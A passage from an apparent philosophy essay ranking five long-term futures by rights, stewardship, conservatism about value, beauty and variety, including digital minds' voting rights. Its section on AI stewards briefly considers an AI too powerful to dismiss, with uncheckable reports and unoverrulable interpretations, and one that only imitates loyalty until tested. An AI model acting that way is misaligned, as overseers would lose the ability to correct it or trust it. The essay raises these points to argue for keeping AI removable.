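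The Principles argue, in part, that no human rights instrument limits rights to people alive now. A sceptical judge could reply that the drafters of those instruments weren't thinking about people not yet born. The Principles have other support, including the many constitutions and laws that recognise responsibilities to future generations, but a state's responsibility concerning people doesn't necessarily give those people a right.

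The Principles are not a treaty and don't bind any state by themselves. A group of experts adopted them on 3 February 2023, after six years of work and consultations with over 200 specialists, according to GI-ESCR, a human rights organisation whose director helped to draft them. Maastricht University classes them as an expert opinion, which more than 75 organisations, experts and scientists have endorsed. *Ararteko's Future Generations as Subjects of Human Rights*, from the Basque ombudsman, calls them soft law, meaning a text that can influence courts and legislators without creating obligations of its own. Liebenberg and colleagues say that the Principles both clarify existing law and develop it, so a court could accept some as law and treat others as proposals. The *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025),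 which runs to about 250 pages, may help courts to distinguish the two kinds.

### Votes for digital minds

The Principles cover "all members of the human family", which leaves out digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the danger of giving such minds too few rights. Owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if it is happy and wants to work, as Bales argues about willing servants. If stopping or greatly altering a digital mind counts as killing it, ordinary software maintenance could involve killing on an enormous scale. People would have a motive to overlook these wrongs, and might train their AI advisers to tell them that digital minds are mere tools.

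Giving digital minds equal votes carries the opposite danger. Suppose there are 10 billion human voters and 10 million digital ones. If the digital population doubles every year, digital voters will outnumber the human ones after ten years. An owner could also copy a loyal mind a billion times before an election, and whoever had the most computers would then win.

The law could reduce the conflict by protecting digital minds from being tortured, deleted or rewritten, while denying them political powers such as the vote. But people without votes have often found that nobody enforces their legal protections. Digital minds could instead get a fixed share of seats, or one vote for each original mind and all its copies. Copies that have lived apart for years may want different things, though, and would reasonably resent sharing a vote.

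Being outvoted does not by itself violate anyone's rights. If digital minds won elections fairly and respected every human's claims, humans would lose control without being wronged. People who give human values special importance could still regard that as a disaster. A temporary limit on digital votes is easy to defend while nobody can prevent mass copying or tell which systems have moral status. A permanent limit would be much harder to justify to digital minds that understood politics as well as humans do.

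### The five futures

Common-sense utopia does well on how people are treated once they arrive, because they can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. But its description doesn't guarantee that its digital minds have rights, or that people reached it without a coup.

Under managed humanity, people's claims are safe but they have few powers. As with dignity, much depends on whether they can take back control, but for rights it also matters whether they gave it up freely. If they can't take it back, the arrangement is unjust at least to later generations, who never agreed to it. If rights protect choices, those generations' comfort doesn't compensate them.

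Untouched cosmos is weaker on rights than on dignity. Its law stops people from settling empty planets even if doing so would harm nobody, and Nozick would ask what gives anyone the authority to forbid that. The people who might have lived on those planets have no complaint, since they will never exist.

Turning all reachable matter into bliss machines would presumably include the Earth, and doing that to people who objected would be a greater violation of rights than any in history. If everyone had already died, the makers might violate no rights. Minds without autonomy can't have rights on the theory that a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. They can have rights on the rival theory that rights protect interests, but a hedonist would say that their interests are already fully satisfied.

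Of the five futures, only Successor civilisation is described as the result of a free choice. The humans who stop having children don't violate the rights of the children they never have, and the last humans keep their own rights for as long as they live. After that, the AI beings could burn every library and level every forest on Earth without violating any human rights, because no humans would be left to hold them.

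## Stewardship: holding the world in trust

If the successors burned the libraries and levelled the forests, most people would think they had done something terrible, even with no human left to complain. One explanation is that they had inherited these things in trust. To describe any trust fully, one has to answer five questions:

1. What does the steward hold?
2. Who is the steward?
3. Who is supposed to benefit?
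4. What counts as taking good care of it?
5. Who can call the steward to account?

These five questions are easy to answer for a family trust. For example, a solicitor might hold a house for two children until they grow up. She must keep it in repair and may not sell it cheaply to her brother, and a court can remove her if she does. When the property is the Earth, or everything we could reach from it, people disagree about the answers to all five.

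### From God's deputies to planetary trustees

*Transformations of Stewardship in the Anthropocene* (Baumgartner, 2018) traces the religious version to Genesis 2:15, where God puts the first man in the Garden of Eden to work it and take care of it. In this view, God owns the Earth, and humanity manages it and answers to God, not to the later generations who benefit. The seventeenth-century lawyer Sir Matthew Hale thought the job included protecting tame and useful animals and cutting back "unprofitable Vegetables", which suggests that humans were the main beneficiaries. More recent interpreters say that God gave every creature a value of its own by creating it or declaring it good.

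The Australian philosopher John Passmore brought stewardship into modern environmental philosophy with *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974). He described the steward as a "farm-manager" who looks after the world as God's deputy, and thought this had been a minority view in the West. He also found a reason to care about later generations that didn't depend on God, in a chain of love in which parents love their children, who will love children of their own. This explains why someone plants an orchard for her grandchildren, but it gives her little reason to worry about people ten thousand years from now.

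Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, based the duty on power instead. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that technology had made it possible for one generation to end human life, and that whoever has power over something vulnerable is responsible for it, as parents are for a newborn. His imperative is to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". By "genuine" he meant that people should remain capable of bearing responsibility themselves, so the survival of the species alone would not be enough. He also thought we should never risk humanity's existence for a chance of improving its condition, which rules out the gamble on a near-best future that the linear total view recommends.

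The American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss set out three duties under this trust in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989). In her view, each generation is a beneficiary of the trust left by earlier generations and a trustee for later ones. It must conserve options by keeping the natural and cultural diversity that later people will need to solve their own problems and pursue their own values. It must conserve quality by passing on the planet in no worse condition than it received it. And it must conserve access by giving its own members fair access to what they inherited and preserving that access for later generations.

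Her standard is far more demanding than Jonas's. A generation that let every coral reef die could still leave the conditions of genuine human life intact, but it would reduce both options and quality. She does allow some exchange, so a generation may use up a metal if it leaves behind a good way of doing without it.

| | Christian stewardship | Jonas | Brown Weiss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the steward holds | Creation | The conditions of genuine human life | The planet's natural and cultural inheritance |
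| Steward | Humanity | Whoever has power over those conditions | Each generation |
| Who benefits | Later people and, for some, other creatures | Future humans | Living and later generations |
| Good care | Following the owner's wishes | Humanity survives and can bear responsibility | Conserving options, quality and access |
| Who can demand an account | God | Nobody in particular | Guardians for the future, where the law provides them |

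Secular versions of stewardship are weakest on accountability. Robin Attfield, a leading defender of the idea, acknowledges in a letter to Times Higher Education that a secular belief in it lacks metaphysical grounds and the motivations that go with them. The bilingual glossary *Stewardship // Liderazgo, administración responsable* reproduces a definition, adapted from Worrell and Appleby, that puts society in God's place and asks stewards to accept "significant answerability to society". But society consists of people now alive, who often gain when the steward neglects people not yet born. The guardians that the Maastricht Principles call for would help, though the present generation would appoint and pay them.

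### The charge of mastery

The eco-theologian Clare Palmer argued in 1992 that the idea of stewardship presumes mastery over nature. The University of Exeter's *Criticisms of stewardship* summarises her case. The idea comes from societies in which feudal landlords left slaves to manage their property, so in her view it carries a message of "power and oppression" and turns God into an absentee landlord. She also objects that it suggests the Earth needs human management, which she calls "obviously a nonsense" given evolution, and that it encourages people to use nature more.

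The point about origins is weak, because decent institutions often have bad origins. Parliaments, for example, began as councils of barons. Her point about management is harder to answer. Life existed without managers for billions of years, and Baumgartner reports that some scientists who call for "active planetary stewards" are willing to consider geoengineering, such as deliberately reducing the sunlight that warms the Earth. A trustee who redesigns what she was entrusted to protect is no longer acting as a trustee. Still, people are already changing the climate, so they have to manage their own conduct whether or not nature needs managing. Attfield maintains that stewardship does not have to be human-centred or managerial, and a steward who recognises how little she understands will often do best to leave things alone.

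In *The Virtues of Stewardship*, Jennifer Welchman (1999) gives an account of stewardship that doesn't require an owner who entrusts something to the steward. A steward, she says, devotes a substantial share of their thought and effort over time to maintaining or improving something, and not primarily for their own sake. Museum curators and parents both do this. People can also appoint themselves stewards, as when someone decides to care for an abandoned kitten she finds at her door.

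Welchman thinks the virtues of benevolence and loyalty motivate most willing stewards. Benevolence is concern for the future good of others, while loyalty is commitment to the people and communities whose ideals and practices formed our characters. A scholar who edits a dead colleague's papers acts from loyalty, and Welchman argues that the same motive could restrain even the last man on Earth from destroying the living things around him. Baumgartner, by contrast, thinks stewardship makes no sense when nobody will come after us. Welchman seems right, since we can understand why an executor carries out a friend's last wishes even if no living person gains from it.

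Welchman answers Palmer's complaints about landlords and slaves, but she accepts that stewardship is human-centred. Following David Hume, she holds that argument can't move people to act for values they don't care about, so an enlightened concern with human interests has to be enough. She also doesn't solve the problem of accountability, because people of the far future need a steward who can't resign, and a volunteer can do so when the work becomes tedious.

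### Keeping what is already there

A steward, as described so far, could still be a maximiser. A trustee who holds shares ought to sell them when better ones come along. If the world is like a fund, its trustees should exchange whatever they hold for anything more valuable, and stewardship becomes the total view applied with unusual patience. Stewardship is a separate standard only if some of the inheritance is like a family home, which trustees have reason to keep even when they could exchange it for something more valuable.

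The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even against something of greater value. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some existing things are valuable for their own sake.
2. Valuing such a thing properly includes valuing it as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it.
3. A better replacement doesn't satisfy someone who values the particular thing.
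4. So we have some reason to keep existing valuable things even when destroying them would make room for something somewhat better.

A maximiser will accept the first premise and reject the second. Suppose a museum could dissolve an old painting and use the pigments for a slightly better one. On a maximising view the trade is an improvement, but a curator who agreed to it would seem to care only about some quantity that paintings contain, not about the paintings themselves. Cohen adds that people value some things, such as a grandmother's ring, because of a special relation to them, and that we must accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to our wishes. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) turn his remarks into a new argument about enhancing human beings. But the argument would apply mainly to wholesale redesign, because an enhancement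 that leaves a person's character intact doesn't replace anything.

The bias covers only what has value, so it gives nobody a reason to keep slavery or smallpox. It also isn't absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* points out. If the bias were 20 per cent, it would protect a forest worth 100 from a replacement worth 115 but not from one worth 150. According to Harry's (2007) Crooked Timber post *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen told readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour his conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths.

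The omission matters a great deal for the long-run future, because a hedonist who wants to turn the Earth into bliss machines expects the result to be millions of times better. A bias of 20 per cent, or even 2,000 per cent, wouldn't stop her.

Cohen's bias also makes it hard to rank futures. Imagine two worlds that differ only in that one has a cathedral on a certain site and the other has an equally fine mosque there. Under this bias, people in each world should keep what they have, so it gives no ranking of the two worlds. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) describes how consequentialists can avoid this problem by counting historical significance as valuable for its own sake. An old forest is then worth more than its replica, and everyone can agree on the ranking. But there may still be stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to create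 more of them. We have much stronger reason not to demolish Chartres Cathedral than to start a building because it might be historic in 800 years.

### Is it only status quo bias?

The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen has turned a well-known irrational tendency into a theory. Jacob Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines status quo bias as a disposition to prefer some state of affairs because it is the status quo. In experiments on choices such as health plans and electricity services, an option becomes significantly more popular when researchers present it as the status quo. Coca-Cola encountered the same tendency in 1985, when customers resented losing the old formula even though the new one had done much better in blind taste tests.

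Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test for detecting irrational bias toward the status quo. Someone who opposes raising human intelligence should consider whether she would like to lower it. If she opposes that too, she has to explain why the present level is about right. The difficulty of switching and uncertainty about the alternative are both legitimate explanations, and the first might justify Americans in keeping their non-metric units. Critics of the bias don't accept that existing or lasting a long time makes a thing good.

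Nebel agrees that being the status quo isn't by itself a reason to prefer something. But he thinks the preference can be fully rational when it rests on a deeper reason that wouldn't exist if the thing weren't already there. A mother wouldn't exchange her daughter for a slightly happier child or a slightly less happy one, even though she doesn't think her daughter's happiness is at the ideal level. She wouldn't because she loves this child, whom she could not have loved if the child had never been born.

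A critic can say that this is love, and that nobody loves most of what we inherit. In a later paper, *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel separates three possible grounds for conserving things, which he calls existential, attitudinal and object-affecting. Roughly, the reason to conserve a thing might lie in its existence, in the attitudes that suit it, or in what our acts do to it. He favours the object-affecting view, which resembles the idea that killing someone is bad for that person, whereas failing to create someone is bad for nobody. Similarly, felling an old forest affects that forest, whereas declining to plant a better one affects no forest.

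Other defenders do not appeal to the status quo. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) holds that certain ordinary features of a thing directly warrant keeping it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to the pain of losing what we are attached to. A defender of the total view can accept Quigley's reason most easily, because she already counts pain. But it protects very little if people can edit their own feelings, since anyone who wanted to clear a forest could first remove the attachment to it.

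The case of the daughter is convincing, so some bias towards what exists can be rational. But the experiments are a reason to give that bias less weight than our reluctance to lose existing things suggests. If people prefer an electricity service merely because they already have it, part of what they feel about forests and cathedrals probably has the same source.

### Humanity as part of the inheritance

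Humanity may itself be one of the things worth keeping. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse than those deaths alone has to explain why. Some point to the happy lives it would prevent. Johann Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, explores a different answer: humanity is valuable for its own sake, and the appropriate response is to sustain it.

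This argument gives us no reason to have as many people as possible. Someone who values blue whales wants the species to survive, without wanting the oceans full of them. A lasting humanity of ten billion would therefore satisfy the argument about as well as one of 10¹⁵. The argument also gives a secular reason for something like Leo XIV's claim in *Magnifica Humanitas* that nothing must replace humanity. That reason would presumably weaken if future lives were miserable, since few people would want to prolong a species in torment for its own sake.

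It is less clear what has to survive. The paper *'Humanity'* notes that Frick raises this question without giving a positive answer, and that people seem to think of humanity as a corporate body, independent of its members. AI systems can't continue humanity if it is a biological species, but perhaps they could if it is a civilisation with languages, sciences and memories, much as a university can survive a complete change of staff.

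Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) adds a reason based on our obligations to past generations, drawing on Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. We inherited farming, mathematics and medicine from people we can do nothing for in return, so the best we can do is pass them on. If humanity ended now, Ord argues, we would betray the trust our ancestors placed in us and lose any chance to make amends for past wrongs.

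People don't normally owe anything for a gift they never asked for, however, and many of our ancestors hoped for things we should refuse, such as the permanent rule of their own empire. Loyalty in Welchman's sense seems a better basis than debt, because we are loyal only to those whose values we have made our own and are proud to share. But someone who isn't proud of anything they inherited has little reason to pass it on.

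### Seven-eighths of the solar system

Trustees also need to know how much they may use. Elvis and Milligan (2019) propose in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* that humanity should use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while economic growth remains exponential. The limit covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets, but not the Sun.

The growth estimate is based on the history of iron because there is hardly any space industry to measure. Around 1800 the world made roughly 500,000 tons of pig iron a year, and by 1994 it was making 500 million tons of steel a year. That thousandfold increase is about ten doublings in 200 years, or one every 20 years, which corresponds to growth of 3.5 per cent a year.

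With steady exponential growth, each doubling period uses up about as much as all earlier periods put together. Once people have used an eighth of the material, they will have used a quarter 20 years later, half after 40 years and everything after 60. The time t left at the one-eighth mark comes from

(1/8) × 1.035ᵗ = 1, so t = ln 8 / ln 1.035 ≈ 60 years.

Elvis and Milligan think people rarely recognise a limit until the last three doublings. They accept that others may reasonably disagree about how long an economy would need to learn to do without new material, but they put the minimum at two doublings and choose three to be prudent. They expect the one-eighth mark to be about 400 years away, and want the rule in place long before then, while few people have a financial interest in breaking it.

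For a long time the rule would hardly limit mining. By their estimate, an eighth of the iron in the main asteroid belt is over a million times the Earth's known reserves of 82 billion tonnes. Without the four largest asteroids, which hold about 60 per cent of the metal, it is still about 600,000 times those reserves. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much as the main belt, but that would delay reaching the limit by little more than three doublings of use.

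The amount of warning the proposal gives depends heavily on the growth rate. The last three doublings would take 105 years at 2 per cent a year, but only 22 at 10 per cent. If automated industry doubled its output every year, they would take three years. To keep 60 years of warning at that speed, people would have to stop at 2⁻⁶⁰ of the total, which is less than a billionth of a billionth. One-eighth is a sensible limit for growth like that of the industrial age. If AI makes growth much faster, it would be better to fix the warning time and let the fraction change, though a fixed fraction is easier to agree on and check.

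Elvis and Milligan mostly aim to protect later users. They use "wilderness" in a "thin" sense, which rules out treating a place as a resource but allows some human impact. Their rule could lapse once growth is no longer exponential. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes stricter proposals, under which we have obligations to the planets and moons themselves. These proposals often use the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent.

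Elvis and Milligan doubt that any central authority could govern the whole solar system. They prefer negotiated arrangements in which restraint in one place offsets heavy use in another. For instance, mass taken from Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count double. They admit that carbon trading has gone badly, and a trading scheme that has to last for centuries without a strong enforcer inspires little confidence.

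### Could an AI system be a steward?

An AI system might keep such a rule for longer than any ministry has lasted. It would not necessarily need feelings to be a trustee. The law already allows companies such as banks to act as trustees, though they have no feelings for the beneficiaries. They have to follow the terms of the trust, keep honest accounts and take nothing for themselves beyond their fee.

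Welchman thinks a willing steward must also care about those she serves. An AI system that learned from human writing fits one part of her account of loyalty surprisingly well, because people formed its character at least as thoroughly as parents and teachers form a child's. But loyalty also requires the system to identify with those people, and one that only imitated loyal humans might behave the same way until loyalty required a sacrifice.

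Removing a bad steward is a more serious problem. A court can dismiss a bank that serves as trustee, but a system able to run a planet might be too powerful to dismiss, and its reports might be too complicated for anyone to check. It would also have to interpret its instructions, including what counts as "genuine human life" after a thousand years. If nobody could overrule its interpretation, it would effectively own what it was supposed to hold in trust. AI systems could therefore do much of a steward's work, but they could be stewards only while someone else was able to remove them. Trustees who delegate normally still have to supervise, so people who handed over the work would keep part of the responsibility.

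### The five futures

Untouched cosmos loses the least of what it inherited, so it probably ranks first on Cohen's view. It is harder to say for whom its people are keeping the rest of the universe. If they hold it for their descendants, a law that permanently excludes those descendants is like a trustee who never lets the heirs into the house. The law is easier to defend if later generations can repeal it, because they then keep every option. Elvis and Milligan's argument doesn't support a total ban, especially for a population that isn't growing.

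Common-sense utopia ranks close behind, or equal if judged by Brown Weiss's duties. Nature on Earth has recovered, many cultures survive, and people have wide access to both. A hundred billion people presumably use much of the solar system, and some moons and asteroids that Cohen would have wanted to preserve may be gone. The one-eighth rule would matter only if their use of new material were still growing exponentially.

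In Managed humanity, the forests and museums may be in excellent condition, but people no longer look after them and are themselves managed along with everything else. Jonas would deny that their lives are genuinely human if they can no longer bear responsibility for anything that matters. The arrangement counts as a trust only if people can dismiss their managers.

A successor civilisation of AI beings may keep everything except humanity. If humanity is a species with final value, its end is a loss that the AI beings' richer lives don't make up for. If humanity is a civilisation, the AI beings may be carrying it on, and Ord's partnership between generations could include them. Even on the first view, it is hard to find anyone who broke the trust, because no particular person had a duty to have a child, though humanity as a whole may have had a duty to continue.

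Bliss machines comes last, because its makers have destroyed everything they inherited, and minds without knowledge can't look after anything. Yet Cohen's bias wouldn't have stopped makers who were sure of hedonism, since they would have judged the replacement vastly better. A steward can condemn what they did only by rejecting their estimate of the value of bliss, or by holding that no amount of bliss could justify the replacement.

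## Beauty and variety: the value of the world itself

The makers of Bliss machines would also turn every mountain and coral reef, and the rings of Saturn, into machinery. Someone who didn't care about stewardship could still object that the result was ugly, or that it was the same everywhere. These are separate objections, because a universe could be beautiful but uniform, or varied but ugly. Both seem to be about the world itself, apart from how anyone in it fares.

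### Two worlds that nobody sees

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought no one would consider it rational to produce natural beauty "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He believed that people who devote themselves to beauty and knowledge can, on calm reflection, justify this only by the happiness it brings. He added that people ordinarily praise such things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce.

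Moore answered him in *Principia Ethica* (1903) by comparing two imaginary worlds, one with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other a single heap of filth. Nobody could ever live in either, so nobody would enjoy the first or hate the second. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist than the filthy one. If we could achieve nothing more valuable, he said, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

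But readers have to picture the two worlds to compare them, and picturing is a way of looking. Anyone who imagines a heap of filth feels some of the disgust she would feel standing next to it, and it is hard to know how much of her preference comes from that disgust.

Moore lost confidence in the argument. Later in the same book he called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of being conscious of it. In *Ethics* (1912) he wrote, tentatively, that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains both feeling and some other form of consciousness, which would mean that an unseen world has no value at all. *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) reports that by 1942 Moore held without much hesitation that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience.

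### The last man

Richard Routley, an Australian philosopher, gave the best-known case of this kind in 1973. The last man alive after a worldwide collapse goes about destroying every animal and plant he can, painlessly if possible. Routley used the case against what he took to be a core principle of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Lamb sets out the argument roughly like this:

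1. If the principle is true, the last man may destroy every living thing.
2. He may not.
3. So the principle is false.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't prove that nature has value for its own sake, and Lamb points out that Routley's 1973 paper never mentions such value. Routley tentatively suggested a different repair, which was to forbid acts that would harm other people if they were there. He didn't think much of it, but under it the last man would be acting wrongly even if forests had no value of their own. Welchman's appeal to loyalty has the same result.

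The last man's act might be wrong only because he does it for fun, so Routley's second case removes that motive. A large population learns that radiation has left everyone infertile. They humanely kill the wild animals, plough up the land and replace the forests with quarries and plantations, perhaps to keep everyone in work and take their minds off extinction. Routley thought they would still be behaving badly. Lamb adds that this version lets us weigh the value of wild things against a real but temporary benefit to people.

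Neither case isolates beauty, because an animal that dies painlessly still loses the rest of its life. A variation by Routley's colleague Stanley Benn isolates it better. Benn thought that if everyone were going to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would have an additional regret if some great works were destroyed at the same time. Paintings have no lives to lose, so this regret must be about the paintings themselves. Lamb doubts that many people share it.

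The philosopher Don Mannison asked what we could say to someone who doesn't share such reactions, since a survey would show how people respond but not who is right. He also held that a world without valuers is a world without values. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, object to settling the question by definition, because a definition that ties value to humans assumes what is in dispute. Mannison's claim is also ambiguous, since value may depend on somebody valuing things without that person having to be present. People alive today can care whether the forests outlast them, just as a woman can care whether her children will be happy after her death.

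### Three positions

Philosophers who think beauty matters to a future can hold at least three different views:

1. Beauty has value even if nobody ever sees it.
2. Beauty makes the world better only when somebody appreciates it.
3. Appreciating beauty is part of wellbeing, so it makes the world better by making someone's life better.

The second and third views are easy to confuse. Suppose two futures contain equal wellbeing, but in one it comes from great music and wild landscapes, and in the other from pleasant, trivial pastimes. On the second view, the future with the music and landscapes is better. On the third, the two are equally good, because the total wellbeing already includes whatever beauty adds to people's lives, and counting beauty separately would count it twice.

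The cases of the unseen worlds and the last man give the first view only a little support, since both can be explained in other ways. The second view is more plausible. Many people would think something had gone wrong if everybody gave up music for an equally enjoyable drug, even if nobody's life went worse. An objective-list theorist can reply that their lives *would* go worse, and it is hard to find a case that separates her view from the second.

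### Wholes and their parts

Moore later held that a beautiful object has little or no value alone but is part of something very valuable when a person appreciates it. He could hold this because he thought the value of a whole bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities.

For example, suppose an unseen waterfall is worth 1 and bare awareness, such as awareness of a blank wall, is also worth 1. Someone's awareness of the waterfall's beauty might be worth 100. The parts account for only 2 of the 100, and destroying the waterfall would reduce the total value by 99. Moore insisted that the waterfall's own value stays at 1 and that the additional value belongs to the whole.

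Moore used the same idea against hedonism. He pointed out that even if nothing is good unless it contains some pleasure, pleasure may not be the only source of value, because the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge, for example, might be worthless without pleasure and still make a pleasant life far better.

If Moore is right, we can't score a future by valuing each thing in it separately and adding up the results. That method would score an orchestra in one city and an audience in another as highly as a concert. We could instead count each concert as a single item, which works when the items have little effect on each other's value. But if 20 features of a civilisation each affect the value of the others, there are over a million combinations to judge, and knowing the value of one may tell us little about the rest.

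If an unseen galaxy had a billionth of the value of one that people appreciate, the 20 billion galaxies within reach would together be worth as much as 20 appreciated ones, which is no longer negligible. But someone who thinks that beauty belongs to wholes has no reason to assume that the values of unseen galaxies add up in this way.

### Whether a second copy adds anything

People who object that Bliss machines would be the same everywhere rely on the value of variety. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software, so a civilisation that found one excellent digital life could run it as often as its computers allowed. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether N identical lives are about N times as valuable as one or only about as valuable as one, and whether it matters if they run at the same time or one after another.

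One reason to think copies add nothing is that there may be only one experience, however many machines produce it. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls this view Unification and argues for the opposite, Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no more pain, and torturing someone would be less bad if an exact duplicate of the resulting brain state existed in another galaxy. Bostrom also thinks the universe is probably infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any new pain or pleasure.

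The opposing argument in *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* is that the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined, so it can't matter. Bostrom offers a way to count them. He imagines cutting every wire and component of a conscious computer lengthwise and slipping insulation between the halves, so both keep running the same program. He thinks one mind becomes two when the insulation goes in, because only then could the halves respond differently to different inputs. With leaky insulation, he finds that the number of experiences can be a fraction, which is strange but still gives an answer.

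Bostrom's arguments about pain seem strong enough to justify rejecting Unification. They show that a second copy has a second experience, but a defender of variety can accept this and still think the second experience adds less to the value of the world than the first.

MacAskill defends that position in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He compares a world of very different people who all live excellent lives with a world of equally many exact copies of the best-off person. Most theories of population ethics favour the copies. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of the best-off person would improve it. The improved world would have the same number of people at the same level as the world of copies, so if only levels of wellbeing count, the two are equally good. The world of copies is therefore better than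 the original varied world. Anyone who disagrees has to say that what the lives are like also matters.

MacAskill argues that most people would choose a long life of many wonderful experiences over endlessly repeating the single best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. He thinks variety across lives should matter too. But a person who repeats one moment forever misses out on other experiences, while in a world of identical lives there may be nobody who misses out on anything, which weakens the comparison. He also points out that Michelangelo's original *David* seems more valuable than any replica. This is better evidence for the value of variety, though the original may seem more valuable because of Michelangelo's achievement in carving it.

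A reader's comment on Forethought's summary of *The Saturation View* raises a different doubt. If every person is a copy of one individual, her friends don't exist, so her friendships are illusions. We may dislike the world of copies because life in it would be worse than described. Copying whole towns, friends included, would remove this problem. A universe of identical happy towns still seems to lack something, though perhaps less than a universe of identical people.

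### Why the value of variety levels off

As a population grows, new lives increasingly resemble earlier ones. If lives fell at random into 1,000 equally likely kinds, the first 1,000 lives would include about 632 of the kinds, and the next 1,000 would add about 230. The value of variety therefore grows more slowly than the population, and stops growing when every kind is present.

MacAskill's theory also makes further examples of the same kind count for less. His simplified model has nine kinds of experience in a three-by-three grid, with similar kinds next to each other. An excellent experience spreads its wellbeing equally over its own square and all adjoining squares, including diagonal ones. A square that receives wellbeing x is worth x/(x + 1), which is always less than 1. Placing all the wellbeing in one kind, at the middle of a side, can be compared with dividing it equally among the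 four kinds at the middles of the sides:

| Total wellbeing | One kind | Four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 600 | 5.9 | 8.9 |

A single kind of experience can never reach 6, because it affects only six squares, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, each experience affects a far smaller share of the possibilities. Copies therefore keep almost their full value until there are very many, so two identical happy lives are worth nearly twice as much as one.

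Another reader asks why there should be a ceiling. A logarithm also grows ever more slowly, but it has no upper limit, so enough copies could still outweigh any varied world. MacAskill replies that there is only so much territory to explore, and he admits he chose some of the theory partly because it gives attractive results. The examples of copied lives and statues support diminishing returns but don't seem to support a ceiling.

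The theory also has the unattractive implication that once a kind of bliss is common enough, giving it to countless more people could matter less than one person's first taste of a new sweet. The reader who raises this case objects that wellbeing would no longer matter for the sake of the person who has it. Counting everybody's wellbeing in full and adding a separate bonus for variety would avoid the problem. But if the bonus has a ceiling and total wellbeing doesn't, the bonus would hardly affect the ranking of futures that fill billions of galaxies. The bonus still seems preferable, since it would be hard to tell a happy copy that her happiness counts for less because strangers share it.

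### Taste, tragedy and suffering

People disagree about what is beautiful, and beings with different senses might disagree with us about nearly everything. If calling a valley beautiful only reports that the speaker likes it, there is no common standard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains Moore's answer to the similar claim about moral judgements. If I merely report that I approve of something and you report that you disapprove, both reports can be true, so we aren't disagreeing. Yet people who argue over whether a dam has ruined a valley do seem to disagree.

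The argument isn't conclusive, because judgements might express feelings instead of reporting them, and feelings can conflict. Moore briefly conceded that this theory had as good a claim to be true as his own. But we can use beauty to judge futures without settling this. If appreciation is what counts, we can ask whether the inhabitants have things they find worth close attention, even if those things would mean nothing to us. Differences in taste are then a reason to want many kinds of beauty.

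Tragedy raises a harder problem, because *King Lear* is beautiful partly due to the terrible things that happen in it. The principle of organic unities seems to allow that, in the same way, a history with wars and famines could be better than a peaceful one. Moore thought it possible but doubtful that adding something bad could improve a whole. However, the suffering in *King Lear* is fictional. The play shows that depictions of suffering can be beautiful, and a peaceful civilisation can still create those.

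Even if real suffering improved the pattern of history, that wouldn't excuse the suffering. Moore holds that a part keeps its value whatever whole it belongs to, so a child's pain is as bad in a magnificent history as in a dull one. The child also has a claim against anyone who hurts her, and the beauty of the result doesn't cancel that claim. Defenders of organic unities can accept both points, but they still have to decide how much a pattern may count when ranking histories. It seems safest to let beauty decide only between histories with about equal suffering.

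Valuing variety creates a similar danger. If repeated suffering counted for less, as repeated happiness does, the billionth identical torture would hardly make the world worse. MacAskill treats the two alike by default, but he leaves the question open and admits that some results for very bad worlds are hard to accept. It would be better to apply diminishing returns only to good experiences, although there would then be no limit to how bad a future could be, and tiny chances of vast suffering could dominate our decisions.

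### The five futures

Bliss machines comes last for beauty on the second view, since minds without knowledge can't appreciate anything. If unseen beauty counts, the makers have also destroyed most of it, unless the machinery happens to be beautiful. If the minds are identical, which is unclear from the description, a defender of variety will think that almost all of them add very little. Varying the bliss would be somewhat better, but it would still leave out every experience that depends on friendship or understanding.

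Common-sense utopia has many cultures, a recovered Earth and plenty of people to enjoy both. Managed humanity might have equally fine landscapes and concert halls, but its managers could reduce variety by giving everybody the same comfortable way of living. Successor civilisation has the widest range of possibilities, because its AI beings might create art and have forms of experience that no human could. They might also fill the galaxies with copies of their most successful members. Human kinds of experience would disappear unless the successors could have them too.

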